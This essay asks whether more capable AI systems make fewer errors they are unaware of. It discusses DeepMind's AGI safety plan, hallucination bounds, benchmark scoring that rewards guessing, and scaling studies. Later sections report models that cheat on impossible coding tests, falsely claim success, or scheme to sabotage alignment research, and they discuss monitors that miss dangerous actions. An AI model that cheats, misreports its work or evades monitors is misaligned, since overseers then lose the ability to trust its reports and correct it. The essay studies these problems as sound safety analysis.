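# Do More Capable AI Systems Make Fewer Mistakes They Are Unaware Of?

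## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make errors, sometimes without warning. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, may decline a question it cannot answer, or may answer and say it is unsure. It may also state something false in the same tone it uses for true statements. An *unknowing error* is a wrong or harmful output from a system that does not detect that the output is wrong or harmful. AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI, usually treats such errors separately from harm by people who deliberately misuse AI and harm by systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes.

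The separation matters because some safety plans assume that systems make fewer unknowing errors as they become more capable, and so devote little work specifically to those errors. The clearest published version of that assumption is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. The paper sets out a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan aims to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity.

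### DeepMind's argument for setting mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues sort harms into four areas. In misuse, a user sets out to cause harm with the system. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. In mistakes, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) running a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it, which burns out the line and causes a power cut. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call mistakes "accidents" in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the laboratory's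 announcement of the plan.

Shah and colleagues attribute AI mistakes to a "lack of capabilities or information", so they see making AI systems more capable as a major part of the remedy. They then leave mistakes out of scope for the rest of the paper, a decision that also depends a good deal on other premises. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Such engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit that this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. Defences that can withstand an attacker should also stop accidents. And plenty of people are already working to make AI more capable, so a safety team hardly needs to add to that work.

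Shah and colleagues base the claim on reasoning about what mistakes are, and at this point offer no measurements of how errors change with capability. They do not say that capable systems stop making mistakes, or that capability is the whole remedy. They also recommend keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings, verifying actions before the system carries them out, and deploying in stages. They expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as systems act more in the world.

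The argument has a gap at the word "information". Making a system more capable helps with a lack of capability almost by definition, but it is less clear what it does for a lack of information. Shah and colleagues mention medicine, where staff often pass on key facts by word of mouth, so a system with access only to the digital records may decide badly. A more capable system reading the same records still lacks those facts. It might suspect that something is missing and ask, which would help a lot. But that depends on recognising what it doesn't know, and a system could learn much more medicine without getting better at that.

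The paper's exceptions are a further difficulty. It describes severe harm from a mistake as most plausible in military applications, where competition pushes people to deploy systems despite the risks, and in scientific research, where a system might develop a dangerous technology without realising it was dangerous. (One example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. If scientists had not already warned of the danger, an AI might have developed it without understanding the risk.) The research case requires a very capable system, since a weak model is unlikely to invent a catastrophic technology by accident. One of the worst kinds of mistake the paper lists therefore becomes possible only as capability increases.

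Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, a long and often critical reply, accepts the core of the argument with little objection. He writes that fixing mistakes is "the whole intelligence bit", and that when there is no intelligent opponent, people can apply the AI's intelligence and their own to the problem as they would to any other. But he points out a missing case, in which the system does exactly what the user meant and the user was wrong.

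### An older split between motive and competence

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) had already separated competence problems from more urgent ones. Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest, and who can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect and still be aligned. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user really prefers oranges. More knowledge would make the AI a better assistant and less likely to make this mistake, but no more aligned. Christiano prefers this narrow definition partly because a broader one would include subproblems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques.

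Christiano also saw that an aligned AI could misjudge whether to ask a question, as well as what the answer would be. It would decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" based on how much the choice seems to matter, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. If it wrongly decided not to ask, it would give no sign of trouble, and knowing more about fruit would not obviously prevent the mistake.

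The split doesn't show that competence problems are less urgent, and it can put the two kinds of work in conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes between harms from AI systems that are highly competent at something and harms from incompetent systems. Researchers worried about incompetence may want to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact, while those worried about an AI takeover may object to that work because it makes systems more competent. A plan that relies on greater capability to fix mistakes should therefore account for its effects on other risks.

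### When a system counts as knowing

DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use in an unusually wide sense. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. If researchers could train a probe (a small model that reads another model's internal activity) to predict the factor, it counts as intrinsic, and the system "knows" it in this sense. Shah and colleagues compare this with a person's unconscious biases.

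*Extrinsic reasons* lie in the situation in which the AI is used. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody told the AI. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on the funeral, which no inspection of the model or its training would reveal.

The power grid case works the same way if the agent never received information about the state of the line. The verdict can change if the maintenance report was among the agent's inputs. If a probe could read from the agent's internal activity that the line was about to fail, then the agent "knew", and on a natural reading the power cut is misalignment, even if the agent had no purpose we would call bad. If the agent had the report but never drew the conclusion, a probe would find nothing, and the power cut again looks like a mistake, this time from a lack of capability.

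The definition departs furthest from ordinary speech when an error comes from training data. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, and flawed cognition with other causes. In one of their scenarios, training rewards a stock-trading system for making money and penalises it for insider trading only when it is caught. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its actions were legitimate, but Shah and colleagues still count this as misalignment. Suppose a language model has learned a wrong drug dose from a careless web page and passes it on to a patient. In the everyday sense, the model does not know that the dose is wrong. But bad training data is an intrinsic reason, so the error may well not count as a mistake under this definition.

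The claim therefore covers fewer errors than the word "hallucination" suggests. People use that word for nearly any falsehood that a language model states fluently and without hedging, and some of those falsehoods result from something in training. DeepMind's argument about capability applies only to the rest. If strong models still produce many factual hallucinations, that is evidence against the looser idea that capability fixes hallucination, but not necessarily against the claim by Shah and colleagues, who could treat many of the cases as misalignment.

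Errors are not easy to sort into the paper's risk areas. Its own present-day example of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic suggestion, adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza, for serious advice. But one could just as well say that training left the model with a tendency to take jokes literally, which would make the fault intrinsic. Mowshowitz dislikes the test for a different reason. He thinks people should look at a system's outputs and results and not tie themselves to intrinsic reasons. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, concedes part of the difficulty in an interview with Filan (2025), *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He says that the risk areas are neither exhaustive nor exclusive, and that their main benefit is to organise mitigations. That seems a fair defence of a work plan, but it is less help to someone who wants to count errors, because two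 careful people could sort the same error differently.

A simpler test is whether the system registers the error at all, whatever the error's source. The wrong dose and the burnt-out line are both unknowing errors by that test. Observers cannot directly see what a system registers, so they mostly work with *confident errors*, which are wrong outputs that carry high stated confidence or no warning. A confident error only suggests that the error may be unknowing, because the model might have an internal signal of doubt that does not appear in its answer.

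The two definitions also call for different tests. Shah and colleagues say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on given inputs, but that assessing mistakes requires looking at the setting in which people deploy the system. A factual quiz can measure confident errors well, but it has hardly any setting, so its results are only loosely relevant to cases involving power lines or funerals.

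### Rarer errors, flagged errors, less harm

Even once "unaware" is defined, the claim that more capable systems make fewer mistakes they are unaware of could mean that errors become rarer, that a larger share of the remaining errors come with a warning, or that total harm falls. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

*Capability* is how well a system performs tasks, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy or success rate. If a model cannot decline to answer, higher accuracy on a test means a lower error rate on that test, so the claim that errors become rarer is close to true by definition. Evidence is needed to show whether capability on one set of tasks brings fewer errors on another, whether every class of error shrinks or only the common ones, and what happens when a model may decline. A model that may decline can become more accurate and also make more errors,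 if it starts to answer questions that it used to leave alone. The mix of errors can also change. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits errors into a consistent part (bias) and an erratic part (variance), and finds that as models become more capable, the overall error rate drops while the balance between the parts changes in a way that depends on the difficulty of the task.

Warnings matter separately because a user can act on a flagged error before it does damage. DeepMind's plan relies on such warnings in its defence against misaligned systems, which includes a monitor, an AI that watches another AI's actions. Dragan and colleagues say the monitor has to detect when it is uncertain whether an action is safe, so that it can reject the action or pass it on for review. If it clears a dangerous action with no sign of doubt, it has made an unknowing error. The plan therefore needs progress on such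 errors as part of its work on misalignment, even though it sets aside mistakes as a risk area.

Total harm depends on more than the model. A rough way to write it is

expected harm = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average cost of an uncaught error.

Better models plausibly lower the second factor, the error rate. People also give better models more work, which raises the first factor, and more consequential work, which raises the last, and they may check the results less. DeepMind's decision to leave mistakes aside depends on a claim about the product of these factors, and only about its most extreme outcomes. But Shah and colleagues' reason for expecting capability to help concerns the error rate.

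### The basic measures, with an example

For a test on which the system may decline, every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an *abstention*, which covers declining, saying "I don't know" and handing a task back. The *error rate* is wrong answers as a share of all questions. The *hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of the questions that the system did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained).

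It measures roughly how often a system that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Here are two invented models on the same 100 questions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 |
| Abstained | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Error rate | 20% | 18% |
| Hallucination rate | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 18 ÷ 98 ≈ 18% |

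The new model is more capable and makes slightly fewer errors, and a smaller share of the answers it gives are false. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it almost always answers anyway, whereas the old model declined to answer half the time. A headline could accurately report either that errors fell or that hallucination rose.

The totals also don't show which answers changed. The new model may have learned the answers to 18 questions that the old model declined and 2 that it got wrong. In that case the new model did no worse on any question, and the hallucination rate rose only because it now correctly answers questions that the old model declined. Or it may have learned the answers to all 20 questions that the old model got wrong, but now answers wrongly on 18 that the old model declined. Both cases produce the same table, so we can distinguish them only by comparing the models'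 answers question by question. A rising hallucination rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more reckless.

The reduction in total harm is easily lost. If people ask the new model about 11% more questions, the number of wrong answers returns to 20. If they caught half of the old model's errors but catch only a third of the new model's because they trust it more, the number they miss rises from 10 to 12.

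Besides abstaining, many systems can give a more graded warning by attaching a degree of confidence to their answers. This confidence can be measured for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

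A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose the new model attaches "82% confident" to every one of its 98 answers and gets 80 of them right, or about 82%. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence scores don't help the user tell which 18 answers are wrong. Now suppose it attaches 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, because answers at 95% are never right, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who learned to distrust anything below 99% would catch every error. Discrimination more directly measures whether errors come with a warning. Good calibration still matters to someone who has to decide how much to rely on an answer and has no record of the model's past performance.

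All of these measures are averages over a set of questions, so they don't show how much harm any single mistake would cause. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) considers a system that passes 99.9% of a benchmark and argues that a safety researcher learns more from the few cases it failed than from its score, because a safety claim has to rule out exactly those failures. In the invented example, 18 wrong answers about the dates of minor battles would give the same error rate, the same hallucination rate and possibly the same AUROC as 18 wrong answers about drug doses. Testing the claim for DeepMind's purposes therefore requires the list of failures and some estimate of the harm each would have caused, as well as the rate.

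## Theory: why errors should shrink, and which ones need not

Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so they expect more capable systems to make fewer of them. The way language models learn gives a more detailed reason for this expectation and also explains why some kinds of error may persist.

### From better prediction to fewer errors

A language model begins as a *base model*, which its developers train only to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Training adjusts the model to lower its *log loss* (also called cross-entropy), which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The loss is close to 0 when p is near 1 and becomes very large as p approaches 0.

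Log loss falls fairly predictably as developers add training text, computing power and *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) accept this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, citing earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, although they mostly argue about what scale cannot fix. A model usually gains knowledge as its predictions improve. For example, it can hardly predict the end of a sentence about the boiling point of mercury without having learned something about mercury.

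Log loss also discourages bluffing, because it is a *proper scoring rule*: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose that "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it otherwise. A model that gives "yes" the probability q has an expected loss of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A forecast of 0.5 raises it to 0.69, and an overconfident forecast of 0.95 raises it to 0.93.

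Calibration alone would not help a user much. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. But log loss also rewards telling cases apart. Suppose the phrase occurs equally often in two contexts, and "yes" follows 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. A model that learns the difference and forecasts 0.9 and 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a constant forecast of 0.7. Its forecasts also show which answers are coin tosses. A fall in log loss can therefore bring better discrimination, which gives users a warning, as well as better accuracy.

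Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply a similar argument to whole language models. Suppose the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up 60% of its output but only 50% of the training data. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the rest up to compensate, would lower the log loss. So no such mismatch can remain if training has reached a minimum and the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues call the size of the mismatch δ and expect it to be small in base models, which measurements broadly support.

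A system that knows more can also check more. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* trained with rewards to write out long reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The check worked because spelling the word out gave R1 information that a quick answer does not use. But a model that has learned a wrong date of birth and consults only its own memory will probably confirm the wrong date.

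These steps make a good case that errors should become rarer and the remaining ones should carry better warnings. The weak point is that log loss rewards accurate probabilities about text rather than about facts. If most web pages repeat a misconception, an excellent predictor of web pages will repeat it. Even when every page is accurate, a likely continuation of the text may be a bad thing to assert.

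### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna", but a model that makes up a whole sentence of this kind will almost certainly state something false. Their proof concerns such *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. It assumes ideal conditions, in which the training data contain no falsehoods and the world does not change.

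If a fifth of the arbitrary facts people write down next never appeared in the training data, a calibrated base model must assign about a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala estimate the unseen share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples. If many facts appeared only once, many more probably have not appeared at all.

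In words, a calibrated base model states falsehoods at roughly the rate of facts seen once in training, or more often. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

H ≥ M − C − 300 × F/W − 7/√n.

Here H is the share of the model's output that states a falsehood, M is the share of facts seen once, C is the model's miscalibration, F/W is the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala call H the hallucination rate, but it is closer to the error rate in the previous section because it is a share of all output. The formula also requires that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

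Suppose a million documents each contain one fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear only once, so M is 0.2. If C is 0.02 and each fact has a million possible falsehoods, then H is at least 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%.

The formula does not include the number of parameters or the model's design. More data would lower H if it turned single mentions into repeated ones. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows.

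They also note that the proof gives no reason for a model to make errors on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or on systematic facts such as sums. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so the invented references that language models became notorious for must have another cause. One possible cause is that the models were too small to store everything, a problem that should lessen in larger models.

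### Generating a statement and recognising a valid one

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions, and to models that may answer "I don't know", by linking the generation of errors to a simpler task called Is-It-Valid. In this task, a program receives statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half plausible errors picked at random, and must label each as valid or invalid.

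Any language model can serve as such a program. Let E be the number of plausible errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If this procedure accepts a false statement, the model has given that falsehood a relatively high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model the missing probability has to go somewhere, and since falsehoods far outnumber truths, most of it goes to falsehoods. Adding up both kinds of labelling error gives

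error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid responses. For a question about someone's birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. If a model's probabilities mislabel 10% of birthday statements, the model must answer birthday questions wrongly at least 19% of the time, apart from the small correction for δ.

This connection is useful because researchers have studied classification errors for decades and know many of their causes. Greater capability removes some of these causes but not others. Some errors come from a model that is too simple for its task. Models that predict each word from the previous two cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", so they fail half the time on such pairs. Better models remove errors of this type, and modern systems hardly ever make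 them. Other errors arise because there is no pattern to learn. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post about the paper, compares this to a program that has to guess a pet's birthday from its photograph. No improvement to the program would make that work. Other problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any practical computation, so even a superhuman system could only guess or decline.

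### Escaping the bound by abstaining

The proofs apply to base models, which developers can change before release. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program does not reproduce the distribution of its training text, so δ is large. But a system can stop imitating how often people write various things and still attach accurate confidence to its own answers.

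Retrieval, in which a system looks facts up before it answers, is another way to avoid these errors. Kalai and Vempala note that it can help even if the database contains only the training data, because the model then doesn't have to store every fact in its parameters. Retrieval works only if somebody has recorded the fact and the system finds it.

News coverage did not always mention these escapes. The German technology news site heise online called hallucinations "apparently unavoidable" in the headline of its report, *OpenAI Paper*. OpenAI's post calls this a misconception, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. A system that was always right would also make no unknowing errors, but OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size and its ability to search and reason, because nobody can determine the answers to some real questions.

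Mohsin and colleagues offer a proof that hallucination is inevitable. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. They add that no program can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running, and that any model that tries must be wrong infinitely often.

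These results are much weaker evidence about AI systems in use than they sound. In the first proof, the "truth" is constructed to contradict the models, and a model counts as wrong even if it declines to answer. The result about whether programs stop allows only "yes" and "no" as answers. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse, and call this incomplete, but for safety an incomplete answer is very different from a false one. Neither theorem gives an error rate, so they do not support the paper's broader claim that failures "scale with capability".

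A model that can abstain doesn't need to know every fact to avoid errors, but it does need to recognise which facts it doesn't know. OpenAI's post notes that this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, so a modest model could in principle be reliable about its own limits. But the Māori example suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically bring self-knowledge. A system that expands into a new subject passes through a stage where it knows enough to produce plausible answers but may not know enough to judge them.

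### Tests that reward guessing

Abstention helps only if developers train for it, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage the opposite. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which is further training on examples, human preferences or rewards. They then compare models mostly on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has confidence c in its best answer, a guess earns on average

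c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c.

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever c is above zero. This is true even of a blind guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose a wrong answer loses k points. A guess made with confidence c then has an expected score of c − k(1 − c), which is positive only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues set k = t/(1 − t), which makes k/(1 + k) equal to t, so answering is worthwhile only above confidence t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, though they print 2, apparently by mistake. At confidence 0.6, a guess has an expected score of +0.6 under plain grading. With the penalty, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

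| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This can greatly affect rankings. OpenAI's post compares two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but the newer one would rank higher with a penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer.

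The derivation shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not that training produces such a test-taker. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence has to come through developers, who plausibly choose training methods to get good benchmark results, though the derivation does not prove that they do.

If the explanation is right, models have doubts about some of the errors they state confidently. A model that is only 60% sure of a date may state it without qualification because unqualified answers score well. A more capable model would guess right more often, but greater capability alone would not give it a reason to express its doubts about the answers it still gets wrong.

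People choose how benchmarks are graded, so this limit should be easier to remove than the one on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, as some human exams state their penalties for wrong answers. Whatever the value of t, a model then does best by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while prominent benchmarks still reward guessing. A developer that trains for caution before the benchmarks change may fall in the rankings, so coordination remains a problem.

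A penalty like this only roughly reflects the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would match that harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between applications and users. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still gives the best expected score under right-or-wrong grading when a search finds nothing conclusive.

### Facts missing from the input

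Sometimes the input does not determine the answer. Suppose 100 patients have identical electronic records, and ten of them have a drug allergy that staff have mentioned only in conversation. A system that reads only the records cannot tell those ten apart from the rest. If it recommends the standard drug for everyone, it will be wrong ten times. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any system could achieve on given inputs the *Bayes error*. In this example it is 10%, however good the system is at medicine.

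Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. This answer does not count as an error under their definition, which considers only the question and the response. Their bounds therefore omit the type of mistake that Shah and colleagues illustrate with a joke told at a funeral.

The best reply is that a capable system can notice missing information and ask for it. The 10% limit holds only if the system has to decide from the records alone, and a system that knows more medicine is more likely to know that records often omit allergies. It can also work out whether asking is worth the time. If an allergic reaction does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of staff time, a 10% risk of one justifies a question that takes up to 100 minutes.

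The strength of this reply depends on whether the gap is of a familiar kind. A well-read system can anticipate unrecorded allergies because medical textbooks cover them, but it can't learn from a textbook that a particular hospital has stopped updating a particular field. Asking also helps only if somebody can answer in time. Right-or-wrong scoring can discourage questions too, because it gives a request for clarification no more credit than "I don't know". OpenAI's published rules for its models, though, say that asking is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

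The system's estimate of the risk may also be badly off. If records mention neither the allergies nor their role in any reaction, the data contain no sign of the problem. A model trained on them could be extremely well calibrated on everything it has seen and still learn that the standard drug is safe for almost everyone.

### Errors that nobody detects

Training reduces errors that a person or an automatic test can detect. For example, a system might make 100 errors, of which graders can detect 80. If further training removes nine tenths of the detectable errors and none of the others, 28 errors remain, 20 of them undetectable. The total has fallen by almost three quarters, but the undetectable share has risen from 20% to about 71%. An observer would see only the drop from 80 errors to 8 and might well trust the system more.

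This matters most for work that people cannot easily check and where a mistake could do great harm. A much-discussed example is alignment research, where some researchers hope AI systems will do most of the work of making later, more powerful systems safe. The obvious danger is *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims and sabotages the research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, first sets scheming aside and asks what could still go wrong. He focuses on evaluation. A system may produce research that appeals to its judges' biases, it may cheat on the measure of success, or its judges may not know how to assess its output.

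He thinks such failures do more harm in safety work than in ordinary AI development. If flawed research spoils the training of a new model, the developers lose time and money but can try again, whereas they may not get another attempt if it leads them to conclude that a dangerous model is safe. People on forums call this kind of plausible but inadequate work "slop", following an argument by Wentworth that also inspired *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment*, a post on how to tell whether automated alignment research will fail. On this view, bad research is a main danger in its own right, because it could do damage even if every test for scheming correctly found none.

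Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, give a fuller version of this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour in the world. If people train an AI on their own flawed judgements of such work, the AI will learn to make errors, particularly ones that people do not notice. It may also make errors unlike any a human would make. The paper gives the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

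A safety assessment can fail even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three pass it is one in a thousand, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance may be close to one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect research done by AI systems to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because copies of one model share their training and parameters.

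Science has usually recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments by Michelson and Morley, and later Einstein's theory of relativity, led them to drop the idea. That error lasted for decades but killed no one. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment lacks such safe feedback, because an over-optimistic assessment could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system. They also expect evaluation to get harder as AI agents improve, because more capable agents produce more complicated research. If so, greater capability would lower the error rate on checkable work but raise the share of errors that nobody catches on other work.

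Their evidence about current systems supports only part of this. They cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results show that systems can behave badly when they cannot succeed honestly. But the developers caught these cases, and a system that cheats may well register that it is cheating. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their argument about undetected errors is mostly a forecast.

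Carlsmith responds to the problem he raises by arguing that people can check much of alignment research. He distinguishes work that people can judge by a number, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking about it. Experiments and mathematical proofs give feedback on much of the scientific work, and humans have a strong record there. He would automate that part first, then use the results to build better ways to evaluate the rest. People can also study how a system's skills carry over to harder problems. If they can mark physics problems at the two easiest levels but not the third, they can train a system on only the first level and test it on the second, which gives some evidence about the third. Companies also have their own reasons to improve evaluation, since poor evaluation holds back many profitable uses of AI. Carlsmith concludes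 that there is a real chance of success, though he also finds failure "unfortunately plausible".

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter is not reassured by the comparison with commercial work, because progress in capability ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only through their own fallible judgement. If so, people might solve the easier problem first without making progress on the harder one. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that having AI systems debate each other or break a problem into smaller parts may help people judge individual claims, but offers no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

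Some experimental evidence supports Carlsmith's optimism. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception. The agents improved results on safety benchmarks while preserving the models' capabilities. Their best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it also worked in a separate audit of behaviour over longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. A method that merely exploited the original benchmark would probably have failed these last two checks. But researchers could score all ten failures, so the agents had a kind of feedback that is missing when someone has to decide whether a whole body of safety evidence is good enough.

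## Experiments that vary model size

Researchers can't adjust a model's capability directly. The nearest substitute is to compare models of different sizes from one *family*, a set of models that a developer has built to much the same design. Size means the number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. Larger models in a family usually score higher on tests, so size is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for capability.

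Two early results seem to conflict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were better calibrated, and so better judges of their own answers. At about the same time, Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, which tests how far models repeat human falsehoods. Larger models did worse on it because they imitated human misconceptions more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, cites the TruthfulQA result as an early case of *inverse scaling*, in which performance falls as models grow.

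Both results are consistent with log loss, which rewards accurate predictions of text even when the text is wrong. TruthfulQA therefore identified a type of error that could become more common as models get larger, but it can't show how common these errors are in ordinary use because it consists of questions likely to produce them. It also tested models that are now several generations old, so its results don't show how newer models would score.

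### Fewer non-answers and more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Their published sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a list. Zhou and colleagues worded each question in 15 ways and classified every response as correct, incorrect or *avoidant*.

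They also wanted to know whether models fail where people expect them to. They asked people how hard the questions looked and used the answers to put all five tasks on one scale from 0 to 100, where the number is the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and a seven-letter anagram about 50.

Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. But they also avoided answering so much less that wrong answers often became more common too. In the GPT family, avoidance dropped sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and was almost absent in GPT-4.

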